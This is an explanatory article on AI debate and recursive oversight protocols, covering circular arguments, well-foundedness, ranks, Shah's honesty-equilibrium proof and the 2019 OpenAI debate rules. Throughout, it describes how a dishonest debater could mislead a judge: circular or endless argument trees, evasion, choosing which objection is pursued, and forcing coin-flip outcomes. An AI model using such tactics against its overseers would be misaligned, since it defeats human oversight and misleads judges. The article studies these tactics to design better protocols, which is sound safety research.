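# How AI debate and recursive oversight protocols rule out circular arguments

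## What is circular support in a debate, and why can a judge miss it?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model that people already trust, decides which argued better. Training rewards the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the idea at OpenAI. Debate is one of a group of methods, often called scalable oversight, that try to apply a small amount of reliable human judgement to problems far too large for any human to take in.

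If a single system gives an answer with its reasons, the judge sees only the reasons that system produced, and the answer may have a flaw too subtle for the judge to spot. A second system could be trained to point out flaws, but its criticisms may themselves be wrong, so they need to be criticised too, and so on. Irving and colleagues extend this process into a debate, in which two systems keep answering each other until the judge has enough information to decide.

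Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped when the matter first felt settled could easily have stopped too early, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. This approach assumes that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

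### From one large claim to one small one

Besides objections and replies, debaters who disagree about a long calculation need a way to narrow the dispute until the judge can settle what is left. Irving and colleagues show how to do this, using prime numbers as an example.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,024. The judge can add two numbers and can test whether a number is prime, but doesn't have time to test a thousand of them. One debater claims there are 173 primes, when there are actually 172. The rules require this debater to give a separate count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to 173. The lower half actually contains 97 primes and the upper half 75, so at least one of the debater's counts is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the debater splits that half in the same way. After ten splits, they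 disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge settles the debate by testing it.

Decomposition means replacing a claim with subclaims that together imply it. A leaf is a claim that nobody breaks down further because the judge can check it directly. In the prime count, each leaf is a claim that a particular number is or isn't prime. The top claim and all the claims below it, down to the leaves, form an argument tree. The full tree for the prime count has 1,024 leaves, and the debate visits one of them.

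In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes, a researcher who had tried out debate rules with human players, said that one debater can be thought of as holding the whole tree while the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If the walk ends at a sound leaf, the judge has some evidence that the whole tree is sound, including the parts that never came up. This inference depends on a competent opponent, because if the opponent takes the wrong branch or gives up halfway, a transcript that shows no flaw is very little evidence that the tree is sound.

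Irving and colleagues also give a formal version of debate, in which the judge is an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. If that algorithm checks one answer together with its written evidence, it can settle the problems in the class NP. If it judges an optimally played debate with polynomially many statements, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE includes recursion over exponentially large trees, provided their depth is polynomial. The theorem therefore concerns arguments that end within polynomially many steps. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and do not expect trained systems to reach all of PSPACE.

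The handwritten-digit experiment in "AI safety via debate" could not involve circular support. Two agents revealed pixels from an image to a classifier that could see only a few of them, and debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Every revealed pixel was a leaf, because its value was always accurate and it rested on no further claim. The result is evidence that opposed agents pick informative leaves, but the experiment did not test whether they would decompose a claim honestly.

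Debate is one of several methods that use recursion. Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a human who passes subquestions to an earlier version of the model. The new model then answers the subquestions in the next round, so each round imitates a deeper tree of questions. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate a system's work with help from assistants they trained the same way on narrower evaluation tasks. Researchers are still working on debate, and some have sketched how a company might use debate training to argue that an AI agent doing the company's research is not sabotaging the results.

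### Two false equations that support each other

The prime count works because half a range is smaller than the whole range. Decomposition as defined above doesn't require subclaims to be smaller than the claim, only that together they imply it. The definition therefore allows circular support, in which a claim depends on a subclaim that in turn depends on the claim.

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a relative of debate, and the discussion of that proposal includes a very small example of circular support. One model predicts what a human will finally think about a question, and a second model writes arguments meant to move the human as far as possible from that prediction. The two repeat this until the prediction stops changing, and people then use the predictor to answer questions.

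In the comments, someone defending the scheme described how a human who can add only two numbers might still get the sum of a long list. The human accepts that a list of one number sums to that number. For a longer list, the human accepts a total when the predictor's own answers for the two halves add up to it. If the predictor is right about short lists, this pushes it to be right about longer ones. Another commenter replied that this depends on every claim being broken into smaller claims, and that nothing guarantees this for arguments in general.

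The commenter's counterexample uses two equations, 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8, each given as the reason for the other. Moving the 5 across the equals sign is valid algebra in both directions, but both equations are false, since 8 − 5 is 3 and 2 + 5 is 7.

Equations this short would fool nobody. The commenter asked readers to imagine much longer ones, where the human can check that one follows from the other but cannot work out either of them. Any judge who needs a debate is in roughly the same position.

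A claim graph makes the trouble visible. It contains the same claims as an argument tree but draws each distinct claim only once, with an arrow from a claim to whatever it rests on:

```
  "8 − 5 = 2"  ── rests on ──►  "2 + 5 = 8"
       ▲                             │
       └───────── rests on ──────────┘
```

No arrow leads out to a leaf. By checking one arrow, the judge learns that if 2 + 5 = 8 is true, then 8 − 5 = 2 is true. By checking the other, the judge learns the converse. Together, the checks show only that the equations are either both true or both false. The true pair, 8 − 5 = 3 and 3 + 5 = 8, passes the same two checks, so a judge who looks only at steps cannot tell the correct answer from the wrong one, however carefully the judge looks.

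A debater might assert that 8 − 5 = 2. When the opponent disputes this, the debater offers 2 + 5 = 8 as the reason, and the judge confirms that the reason would be sufficient. When the opponent disputes the reason, the debater supports it with 8 − 5 = 2, and the judge again confirms that the step is valid. If the judge scores each exchange separately, the debater has answered every challenge without a faulty inference. But each claim is supported only by the other, and a judge who examines the steps one at a time never checks how they fit together.

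Drawing the argument as a tree can hide the fault further. A tree gives each appearance of a claim a place of its own, so the circle looks like an ordinary argument that happens to be deep:

```
"8 − 5 = 2" → "2 + 5 = 8" → "8 − 5 = 2" → "2 + 5 = 8" → …
```

The repetition is easy to see when the circle has only two short claims. But the judge in a real debate sees only part of one path through the tree or graph. If the circle ran through forty claims and the debate allowed twelve steps, no claim would appear twice in the transcript. Some oversight schemes show each human a single step without the rest of the argument, so that person can't detect a circle of any length.

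### Circles, endless chains and false leaves

Circular support is one of three ways an argument made of valid steps can support a false claim. The same equation can illustrate the other two. Suppose the judge cannot subtract but knows that adding 1 to both numbers, or taking 1 from both, leaves their difference unchanged, and that subtracting 0 changes nothing.

A debater could then use an endless chain, arguing that 8 − 5 = 2 because 9 − 6 = 2, which holds because 10 − 7 = 2, which holds because 11 − 8 = 2, and so on upwards. Every step is valid and no claim repeats, so a search for repetition would find nothing, but the chain never reaches a claim that the judge can check.

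If the argument instead lowers both numbers by 1 at each step, the claim that 8 − 5 = 2 rests on 7 − 4 = 2, and four more steps lead to 3 − 0 = 2. This argument ends in a false leaf. A judge who checks the leaf will see that 3 − 0 is 3, so the argument fails. A false leaf does damage only if the judge checks it incorrectly or the debate follows another branch and never reaches it.

Anyone who follows the 8 − 5 circle, asking what each claim rests on, keeps returning to the same two equations and never reaches a leaf. So every circle gives rise to an endless chain. An endless chain need not contain a circle, though, because the debater may never run out of new claims, as in the climb through 9 − 6 and 10 − 7. If only finitely many distinct claims are available, an endless chain must eventually repeat one, which creates a circle.

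Both cases lack a property that logicians call well-foundedness. A support relation is well-founded when no chain of claims, each resting on the next, goes on forever, so every chain ends in a leaf. The downward argument to 3 − 0 = 2 is well-founded but still wrong, so the judge still has to check the leaves that well-foundedness guarantees.

A rule that stops one of these failures can miss another. A ban on repeating a claim would stop the 8 − 5 circle but not the climb through 9 − 6. A limit on the number of steps would stop both, but the debate would end at a claim that nobody has checked, and another rule would be needed to decide who loses. Requiring every subclaim to be smaller than the claim it supports, by some agreed measure, would exclude the circle and the climb while allowing the descent to 3 − 0, where the judge can catch the lie.

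Such rules can also put honest debaters at a disadvantage. Barnes pointed out to Filan that a model may know something only as a rule of thumb that worked on all its training data. To verify such a claim, a judge might have to go back through the data, which is hardly possible for every claim of this kind. The claim could be true and still have no short path to a leaf, so a judge who reaches no leaf cannot conclude from this alone that the debater was lying.

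## Why do subclaims that always get smaller rule out a circle?

Suppose every claim in an argument has a whole number, and every subclaim must have a lower number than the claim it supports. This makes the 8 − 5 circle impossible. If "8 − 5 = 2" has the number 6, then "2 + 5 = 8", which supports it, can have 5 at most. But "8 − 5 = 2" also supports "2 + 5 = 8", so its own number could be 4 at most, which contradicts the 6 it started with. A circle of forty claims fails in the same way, because a number that falls at every step cannot return to its starting value.

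Falling numbers do not always rule out an endless chain, however. A debater might claim that a machine ran without a fault for an hour because it ran without a fault in each half-hour, which it did because it ran without a fault in each quarter-hour, and so on. The period shrinks from 1 hour to 1/2 to 1/4, and the chain never ends. A chain of falling whole numbers must end if they cannot go below zero. Starting from 6, they can fall at most six times. A claim's rank is a whole number, never below zero, that is higher than the rank of any of its subclaims, so a chain of subclaims beneath a claim of rank r can have at most r steps.

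In the downward argument from 8 − 5 = 2 to 3 − 0 = 2, the number being subtracted serves as a rank because it gets smaller at each step, from 5 to 0. The upward argument through 9 − 6 and 10 − 7 has no possible rank because it never ends. Whatever whole number the debater gave the first claim, they would eventually run out of smaller ones for the later claims.

### What "well-founded" means exactly

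Mathematicians define well-foundedness without using numbers. Write y ◁ x for "x rests on y". The relation ◁ is well-founded on a set of claims if every non-empty subset S has a minimal element, which is a claim m in S such that no claim s in S satisfies s ◁ m. Whichever claims we pick, at least one of them rests on none of the claims we picked, including itself.

The 8 − 5 circle fails this test because its two equations rest on each other, so neither is minimal. The upward chain fails too, since each of its claims rests on the next one up. The downward chain passes because, in any selection of its claims, the claim with the smallest number being subtracted rests on nothing else in the selection.

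This definition is equivalent to the simpler one, that no chain of "rests on" goes on forever. The claims in an endless chain would form a subset with no minimal element. Conversely, if a subset has no minimal element, we can start at any claim in it and forever keep moving to another member that the current claim rests on.

The definition lets a judge draw one large conclusion from many small checks. Suppose that every leaf is true and every step is valid, so that a claim is true whenever all its subclaims are. If any claim in the argument were false, the false claims would form a non-empty subset, which would have a minimal element. This minimal false claim would have no false subclaims, so the valid step would make it true, which is a contradiction. Therefore every claim in the argument is true.

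The same reasoning fails on the 8 − 5 circle. Both equations are false, but the subset containing them has no minimal element, so no contradiction arises. However carefully the judge checks the steps, valid steps and true leaves guarantee the conclusion only if the argument is well-founded.

The mathematics alone doesn't make a debate usable, because a minimal claim rests on nothing, but so does a bare assertion. The rules of the debate must also let debaters stop only at leaves, which the judge can check directly.

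### Finite trees, and trees without a depth limit

An argument with finitely many distinct claims is well-founded exactly when it has no circles, because an endless chain would have to repeat a claim. If the argument has N distinct claims and no circles, every path stops after at most N − 1 steps.

Arguments can also draw on an unlimited supply of claims, as the climb through 9 − 6 did. Even then, if every claim has finitely many subclaims and every path ends, the whole tree is finite. This result is known as Kőnig's lemma. Suppose the tree were infinite. The top claim has only finitely many subclaims, so at least one of them must have infinitely many claims beneath it. The same is true of at least one of that claim's subclaims, and so on. Following these claims gives a path that never ends, which contradicts the assumption that every path ends. A finite tree has a longest path, so some depth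 limit is large enough for it.

When a claim has infinitely many subclaims, the length of the debate can depend on which one the opponent picks. Take the claim that, for every positive whole number n, the first n odd numbers add up to n². It has one subclaim for each n. The subclaim for n = 5 is that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25, and it rests on the subclaim for n = 4, that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, because 16 + 9 = 25. If the opponent picks n = 5, the debate takes four such steps to reach n = 1, where the judge can see that 1 = 1². If the opponent picks n = 1,000,000, it takes nearly a million steps if the debaters go down one number at a time.

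Every path in this tree ends, so the argument is well-founded, but no depth limit fixed in advance covers all the paths. The top claim can't have a whole-number rank, because that rank would have to exceed the ranks of all its subclaims, which grow without limit. (Set theorists extend the whole numbers with larger "ordinals" for such cases.) Requiring whole-number ranks is therefore slightly stricter than requiring well-foundedness, but it lets the judge know from the start how long the debate can last.

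### An honest debater with a finite tree

None of this shows that a true answer has a finite argument tree. Many discussions of debate assume it does. They call this assumption factored cognition, the idea that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small, separate pieces of thinking. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (Demski, 2020) is an attempt to justify debate without that assumption. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah set out a strong and a weak version of the assumption.

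In the strong version, a human faced with any question can either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine the answers to get the right result. The weak version starts from a question Q with a correct answer A. It holds that there exists a tree of decompositions arguing for A with these properties:

- At every leaf, a human can verify that the answer is correct.
- At every other point, a human can verify the answer on the assumption that the answers to its subquestions are correct.
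- The human never verifies an incorrect answer when given correct subanswers.

The weak version requires only that the tree exists. In a debate, the debaters have to find it, so Shah paired the weak version with a second assumption, that the debaters are powerful enough to find the full tree. Similarly, someone who already knows a proof can lay it out in steps that a student can check, even if the student would never have found it. The strong version is necessary for HCH, an idealised tree of humans in which each answers a question by putting subquestions to further humans of the same kind, because these humans have to think of the subquestions themselves.

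Shah then argued that an honest first player always wins a turn-based debate of unlimited length. The honest player has a finite tree for the correct answer and begins at the top by stating the answer together with the answers to its subquestions. The opponent must then concede or dispute one of these subanswers. The disputed subanswer is the top of a smaller tree within the original one, and the honest player defends it in the same way. Each dispute brings the debate at least one step closer to the leaves. Because the tree is finite, the opponent eventually concedes or reaches a leaf, which the judge verifies in the honest player's favour.

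An honest first player wins every time, so it gains nothing by switching to another policy. In game theory, this makes honesty an equilibrium policy. Shah argued that if both players speak at once, similar reasoning gives honesty at least an even chance of winning, which is the most any policy can guarantee in a symmetric zero-sum game.

The proof is short because it assumes a lot. It assumes that the tree is finite, which Shah's original wording of the weak version did not mention, though he later suggested that it should. It also assumes that the debate has no time limit, since the honest player's tree might be too deep for any practical debate to reach the bottom. For debates limited to N steps, every question would need a tree at most N steps deep, and Shah wrote that this is presumably not the case. Finally, the proof assumes that the judge gets every step and every leaf right and that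 the honest player knows the tree.

The assumption most open to challenge is that the opponent must dispute one of the stated subclaims or concede. Demski accepted the proof only on that condition, because an opponent who may answer with a rival argument can avoid the honest player's tree entirely. The condition is fair only if a faulty argument always has a fault among its listed subclaims. One way to ensure this is to list the inference as a subclaim too: "if these subclaims are true, the claim is true". Anyone who rejects the conclusion must then reject at least one item, which may be the inference itself.

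Demski also denied that every correct answer has a tree. His example was the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If Plato ate fish but no surviving evidence could ever establish this, "fish" would be correct and no argument of any size would support it. Shah replied that by "correct" he had meant the answer people would want from an AI system if they knew everything the system knows. Here, that answer would be that nobody can tell from the available information, or perhaps a guess based on the usual ancient Greek diet. If the opponent objects, the honest player can challenge the opponent to give a better answer, and the opponent will fail. Shah's definition rescues the hypothesis but narrows it, because debate is then a method for finding what the debaters could justify, which may fall short of what is true.

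The proof also covers only an honest first player. The weak version guarantees a finite tree for the right answer, but a dishonest first player can still give a circular or endless argument for the wrong one. Ranks close this gap if the rules impose them on both players. Suppose the first player's claim is false and the judge accepts only valid steps. Then at least one of the subclaims must also be false, and an honest opponent who can identify it disputes it. That subclaim has a lower rank than the claim it supports, so this cannot repeat forever. The debate ends at a false leaf, where the judge rejects the claim. The falling rank has the same role here as the finite tree in Shah's proof.

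### Three steps through a list of eight numbers

The list-summing example from the discussion of *AI safety via market making* illustrates both versions of the descent. A judge who can add only two numbers might need to check that the list 4, 7, 1, 9, 3, 6, 2, 8 adds up to 40. A claim's rank is the length of the list it is about. The list of eight splits into two lists of four, each of which splits into two lists of two, and each of those into two single numbers. The single numbers are the leaves, because the judge can see that the "sum" of a list containing only 8 is 8.

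A dishonest debater claims that the total is 43. The rules demand a claimed sum for each half, and the debater offers 21 and 22. The judge confirms that 21 + 22 = 43. The first half really does add up to 21, so the opponent disputes the second. The debater splits 22 into 9 and 13, and then splits 13 into 2 and 11:

```
4 7 1 9 3 6 2 8    claim: 43    true sum: 40    rank 8
        3 6 2 8    claim: 22    true sum: 19    rank 4
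            2 8    claim: 13    true sum: 10    rank 2
              8    claim: 11    true sum:  8    rank 1
```

The judge looks at the last number, sees an 8, and rejects the claim. This check took three splits, three additions and one look at the list. Checking the whole tree would have required reading eight leaves and doing seven additions.

The claim was 3 too high at the start and still 3 too high at the end. Valid additions can move an error but cannot remove it. The debater could have split the error between the two halves, but then both would have been wrong and the opponent could have disputed either. If the debater had honestly claimed 40, with halves of 21 and 19, every path would have ended at a number that matched the list.

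The rank limits the number of steps, and the way the debaters split the claim determines how many they use. They could remove one number at a time from a list of eight instead of halving it, which gives lists of length 7, 6, 5 and so on. That argument still obeys the rank rule and has the same eight leaves, but it can take seven steps. For 1,024 numbers, halving takes 10 steps and removing one number at a time can take 1,023.

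As in the prime count, the short path is convincing only if the opponent can identify which half is wrong at each split. An opponent that picked halves at random would have a one-in-eight chance of finding a single false leaf among eight. After thirty splits, the tree would have over a billion leaves, and the chance would be less than one in a billion.

### From a path of length n to a tree of 2ⁿ leaves

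A balanced tree with n levels of splits has 2ⁿ leaves, but a debate takes only n steps to reach one of them. Irving and colleagues point out that splitting also helps with arguments that look like one long sequence. The debater states what has been established by the halfway point, and the opponent chooses which half to examine.

They apply this to a simulation, such as a physics model that runs one small step at a time. One debater states the final result and the state at the halfway point. Each round then halves the number of steps in dispute, as in the prime count, until one step is left and the judge can run it. A simulation of a million steps takes about twenty rounds.

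The simulation must be deterministic, however. If each step includes random noise, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely improbable. The disputed period still shrinks, and the single step at the end passes the judge's check, but the answer is misleading. A rank cannot fix this, because subclaims that each step is plausible do not imply that the whole simulation is plausible.

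Write H for the polynomial-time algorithm that acts as judge in the general result of Irving and colleagues. The two debaters alternate statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on about a question q. The first debater wants H to output "yes" and the second wants "no". The first debater can force a "yes" exactly when this formula is true:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". So there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, with H outputting "yes" at the end. Formulas like this capture the class NP with one statement and Σ₂P with two, and each further statement moves up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the size of the question, the formulas capture all of PSPACE.

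The proof takes only a few lines because, by a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem has a formula of this form. Debate turns the formula into a game. If each statement is a single yes-or-no choice, n statements give 2ⁿ possible transcripts, which are the leaves of the tree. Under optimal play, H can decide the question from one transcript of length n.

Here too, the number of statements left to make is a rank. It starts at n and falls by one each turn, and H gives its verdict when the number reaches zero. So the theorem requires a length fixed in advance and a judge who can assess any finished transcript, but it doesn't require each statement to concern a simpler question than the last.

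This also separates the theorem from weak factored cognition. Shah allowed trees whose depth grows faster than any polynomial, and he noted that placing a question in PSPACE would require a polynomial limit on depth. His proof therefore covers some debates that are much too long for Irving and colleagues' theorem.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures human oversight by the number of queries the judge makes to the transcript. It shows that O(log n) queries, where n is the size of the question, are enough for any problem that a polynomial-length debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide. Doubling the size of the question adds only a roughly constant number of queries to that bound. Like the PSPACE theorem, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it does not show that people could make the necessary judgements reliably.

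### What happens when a debater only declares a rank

In the list example, the judge can confirm each rank by counting the numbers in the list. Suppose instead that the debaters simply announce a rank with each claim, and that the only rule is that the announced number must fall. It follows from the definitions that the 8 − 5 circle can obey this rule for a while:

| Declared rank | Claim | What the judge finds |
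|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 − 5 = 2 | It follows from the claim below |
| 2 | 2 + 5 = 8 | It follows from the claim below |
| 1 | 8 − 5 = 2 | It follows from the claim below |
| 0 | 2 + 5 = 8 | False, because 2 + 5 is 7 |

The ranks fall correctly, and every step is valid. At rank 0 the debater can give no further reasons, so the judge has to check 2 + 5 = 8 directly, and the argument fails. If the judge had accepted the rank-0 claim on trust, the judge would have accepted the false conclusion too. If the equations had been too long for the judge to work out, the outcome would have depended on the rule for claims that nobody can verify. The circle still fails if the rule is that the debater who makes such a claim loses, but it may succeed if the judge chooses the debater who sounds more convincing.

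The circular argument reached rank 0 because "8 − 5 = 2" appeared twice, first with rank 3 and then with rank 1. Those ranks belonged to turns in the debate, so they were just a countdown, whereas a rank in the full sense belongs to the claim itself. Each distinct claim appears only once in the claim graph, so "8 − 5 = 2" can have only one rank, and repeating the claim with a different rank breaks the rules. To enforce this, the judge has to record earlier claims and recognise when one is repeated.

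A countdown is still useful because it forces every argument to end. But the debater chooses the starting number, and the rules allow a rank of ten million, which could make the argument too long for any judge to follow. A practical protocol therefore also needs a depth limit. Falling ranks also don't show that the claims are getting easier. In the table, the claim at rank 0 is exactly as hard as the claim at rank 2.

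A countdown can replace a real measure of size only if the honest debater can reach checkable leaves before it runs out. This is always possible when the tree is finite, because the debater can give each claim a rank equal to the length of the longest path beneath it. This rank falls at every step and is zero at the leaves. The honest debater knows the tree and can calculate the rank, but the judge can't confirm it at the outset without seeing the tree.

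### Questions with no obvious smaller case

Claims about whether a policy is fair or a plan is safe usually have no measure of size comparable to the length of a list or the number of steps in a simulation. A lawyer might argue that a witness is reliable because her account matches the documents, and that the documents are genuine because the witness recognises them. Each claim lends some support to the other, but neither is plainly smaller, so a judge who wanted to forbid one of these steps would have no basis in the subject matter for choosing which one.

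In the discussion of *AI safety via market making*, Demski suggested that people would naturally prefer arguments built up from simpler cases. To sum a list that ends in 12, they might trust that the earlier numbers add up to 143, then add 12 to get 155. They would find this more convincing than starting from a longer list's sum and subtracting. If so, correct answers could spread during training from short lists to longer ones. But Demski added that the idea is much less natural outside such computational settings, where there may be no obvious simpler case. Shah agreed and called this his main claim. He was willing to rely on shrinking subclaims for simple algorithmic problems, and regretted using arithmetic to illustrate his worry.

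Evan Hubinger, who proposed market making, argued that a human could in principle arrange the support for any computable claim so that it never runs in a circle. Shah replied that no human would manage this in practice, and compared it to the idea that a human could in theory write down a perfect reward for an AI system. Both may be right. A computation that halts leaves a finite, ordered record of its steps, but that order is of little use to someone who cannot see the record or relate it to the question.

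Obvious substitutes for a measure of size, such as sentence length, work badly. A short sentence can depend on definitions from many pages earlier. Requiring each subclaim to be shorter would also penalise sound reasoning. In algebra, replacing x × (y + z) with x × y + x × z makes an expression longer, yet anyone who keeps multiplying out brackets this way must eventually finish, because a rank other than length gets smaller at each step.

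Requiring each subclaim to assert less than the claim it supports would also exclude good arguments. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. This is awkward to prove step by step, because knowing that one sum is a square does not show that the next one is. The usual proof uses the stronger claim that the sum is exactly n², which makes each step easy. An honest debater should be free to use this stronger claim as a subclaim, even though it asserts more than the original.

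Fuzzy questions also make it harder to tell whether subclaims imply the claim. In the list example, the judge combines two subclaims by adding. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could handle a body of evidence similarly, with one side summarising it and the other challenging any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when a simple operation such as addition combines the considerations, but they don't know whether it works in general. Someone choosing between Alaska and Bali might weigh beaches, cost and the weather in February. Each of these is narrower than the question of where to go, so in one sense the subclaims are smaller. But no agreed operation combines the three answers into a choice, so two sensible judges could accept all three and choose different destinations.

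## Can a debater still win with an argument that circles or never ends?

If nobody can say which claims are smaller than others, falling ranks are hard to enforce, so the other rules of the debate have to stop a circular argument from winning. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes rules that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They had started with free-form debates between people, who took turns writing up to 350 characters. The dishonest debater often ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or kept repeating the most convincing part of the argument. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably find the right answer.

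The team therefore made the debaters pick one disputed point and argue about it. They wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts.

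### The rules, round by round

Each round starts with a claim and an objection to it. One debater defends the claim and the other defends the objection. The debate also has a depth limit, which says how many more times the debaters may move to a narrower dispute. A round has these steps:

1. Both debaters argue at the same time. Each supports their position with two to four claims, and the whole argument, including the claim or objection it supports, may have at most 250 characters.
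2. Both debaters write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters. They can object to a single claim or to the structure of the argument.
3. If the depth limit is above zero, each debater concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. If any objection is challenged, one of the challenged objections becomes the subject of a new round, and the depth limit falls by one. Whoever wins the new round wins the whole debate.
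5. If the depth limit is zero, or both sides have conceded every objection, the judge decides the debate. This step is called arbitration.

At arbitration, the judge receives all the rounds in one document but should mostly consider the last, using the earlier rounds for context. The judge decides whether the claim with its objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. The instructions tell the judge to assume that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and make true claims.

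Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. The dishonest debater says 9, and the honest debater says 8. They next disagree about whether there are 5 or 4 primes up to 10, and then about whether there are 2 or 1 from 6 to 10. The judge can settle the last dispute by checking those five numbers, of which only 7 is prime.

Each debater must present an argument and attack the other's. This is because an earlier, looser format let a dishonest debater break the problem down in a misleading way, using claims that were each true, while the honest debater could only criticise. The rules also let debaters question an earlier copy of their opponent, a method called cross-examination that is mainly meant to catch shifts in meaning.

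### A circle that fits inside the debate

A debater who argues in a circle from 8 − 5 = 2 to 2 + 5 = 8 and back does badly under these rules. In the first round, the dishonest debater supports 8 − 5 = 2 with 2 + 5 = 8 and the fact that a 5 can move across the equals sign. The opponent objects that 2 + 5 is 7, and the dishonest debater challenges the objection. In the second round, the dishonest debater must defend 2 + 5 = 8, and does so with 8 − 5 = 2.

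The opponent can now object that the argument is circular, because it relies on the claim already in dispute in the first round. If the debater challenges this objection, the third round is about whether the argument goes in a circle. The judge can settle this by looking back two rounds at what the debaters wrote, without doing any subtraction.

In the discussion of market making, Demski asked whether debaters could use circular arguments as easily as the models in that scheme. Shah thought debate was probably better protected, though he said he had barely considered the question. He reasoned that the judge in a debate sees a whole path down the argument tree, so the opponent can point to a repeated claim. HCH lacks this protection because a human lower in the tree may see only their own subquestion.

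The OpenAI rules make repetition easier to see by letting debaters number a piece of text, such as (3), and use that number later to save space. The judge can trust that the number refers to the original text. If a debater supports (3) with (5) and later supports (5) with (3), the circle is obvious. The debater can hide it by rewording the claim instead of using its number, and the opponent then has to show that the two versions mean the same thing.

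The protection also depends on the opponent pointing out the circle. If a debate ends early because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge is told to assume there are no obvious objections to the other claims. So if the opponent misses the circle, the judge treats the silence as a reason to believe the circular argument.

### When the circle is longer than the transcript

Two debaters can together write about 1,000 characters per round, not counting replies to objections. Ten rounds come to about 1,700 words, which is most of what a judge could read carefully in ten minutes. A circular argument with twenty claims would not return to its first claim before such a debate ended, so the opponent would have no repeated claim to show the judge.

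Shah hoped that some combination of three things would deal with such cases. The debate might end in a stalemate instead of a win for the circular debater, since neither side could refute the other. Most important questions might need only short debates. The other debater could also defeat the strategy by warning early that the debate couldn't be decided in the time available.

A stalemate is a better outcome than a dishonest win, but the 2019 rules don't allow draws. The judge has to pick a winner at the depth limit. If the judge has no other evidence, they have to guess, and the circular debater wins about half the time. Barnes and colleagues list this as a concern, because a dishonest debater who expects to lose might delay, cause confusion or force a draw some other way.

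How much harm a circular argument does depends on whose argument the debate follows. Suppose the honest debater always wins when the debate follows the honest argument, and the judge guesses at random when it follows the circular one. If a coin toss decides which argument to follow, the honest debater wins 75% of the time. If the dishonest debater decides, the honest debater wins only 50% of the time, so training no longer rewards honesty over circular argument.

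The same problem limits the second reply. Halving keeps many honest arguments short, but that doesn't help if the debate never follows them. The dishonest debater chooses how long the circular argument is and can make it longer than any debate the judge has time to read.

An early warning could help if the judge had a way to check it. But a circular debater can also say that the honest argument won't finish in time, and at the start the judge has seen neither argument in full. The warning is more useful when the honest debater can add that their own argument will reach a leaf in, say, six moves, because the judge can follow it that far and see whether it does.

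### Two plus two is five

An endless argument contains no repetition to find, even in a very long transcript. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski worried about "flawless but non-well-founded argument trees", in which each step looks valid but some chain of support never reaches a leaf. He thought a dishonest player would have reason to use one even against an honest opponent, because it would otherwise lose.

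He gave an example in which a user asks for 2 + 2. The first player answers 4 and breaks the question into three subclaims: 2 − 1 is 1, 2 + 1 is 3, and 1 + 3 is 4. This moves 1 from one two to the other, which leaves the total unchanged. If the three subclaims are true, the answer must be 4.

The second player doesn't dispute any of these subclaims, but argues that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 3 is one more than 2, so 2 + 2 must be one less than 6. When asked which of the first player's assumptions is wrong, the second player says they don't know. The first player's argument tree might be huge and take a long time to search, but the argument for 5 implies that the tree contains a mistake. The second player then asks the first player to find a mistake in the argument for 5.

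The first player can answer that 2 + 3 is 5, not 6. But disputing 2 + 3 = 6 takes the debate into the second player's tree, where the second player can support it with 2 + 4 = 7, then support that with 2 + 5 = 8, and so on. Each sum is too high by one, and each follows correctly from the next. As in the 8 − 5 circle, these short sums stand in for ones too long for the judge to work out.

The honest tree would have settled the question in one move because its three subclaims are all easy to check. The dishonest player avoided this by answering the argument with a rival one and getting the opponent to respond. The proof that an honest first player wins therefore requires the opponent to either dispute one of the stated subclaims or concede.

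The first player could ask how large the second player's tree is. If debates could go on forever, any answer would eventually turn out to be false. Demski pointed out that in a finite debate of unknown length, the second player can name a very large number and expect the debate to end before it is proved false. The second player could also avoid the question, unless the judge treats repeated evasion as a sign of lying.

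### Who decides where the debate goes next?

Shah replied that he preferred the OpenAI rules, in which both sides make claims and each has to recurse into the other's argument. Demski reread the rules and found that they don't require this. Each player "may" make objections, so a dishonest player can decline to object and build up their own case. The rules also don't define how to choose the next objection when several are open. Barnes and colleagues let the malicious debater choose, as a deliberately hard test of the protocol.

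In the 2 + 2 debate, the dishonest player can therefore choose the honest player's objection to 2 + 3 = 6. The next round is then about 2 + 3, and later rounds can continue up the endless tree without returning to the three easy claims that support 4. The depth limit eventually ends the debate, but the last round is about a claim the judge still can't check.

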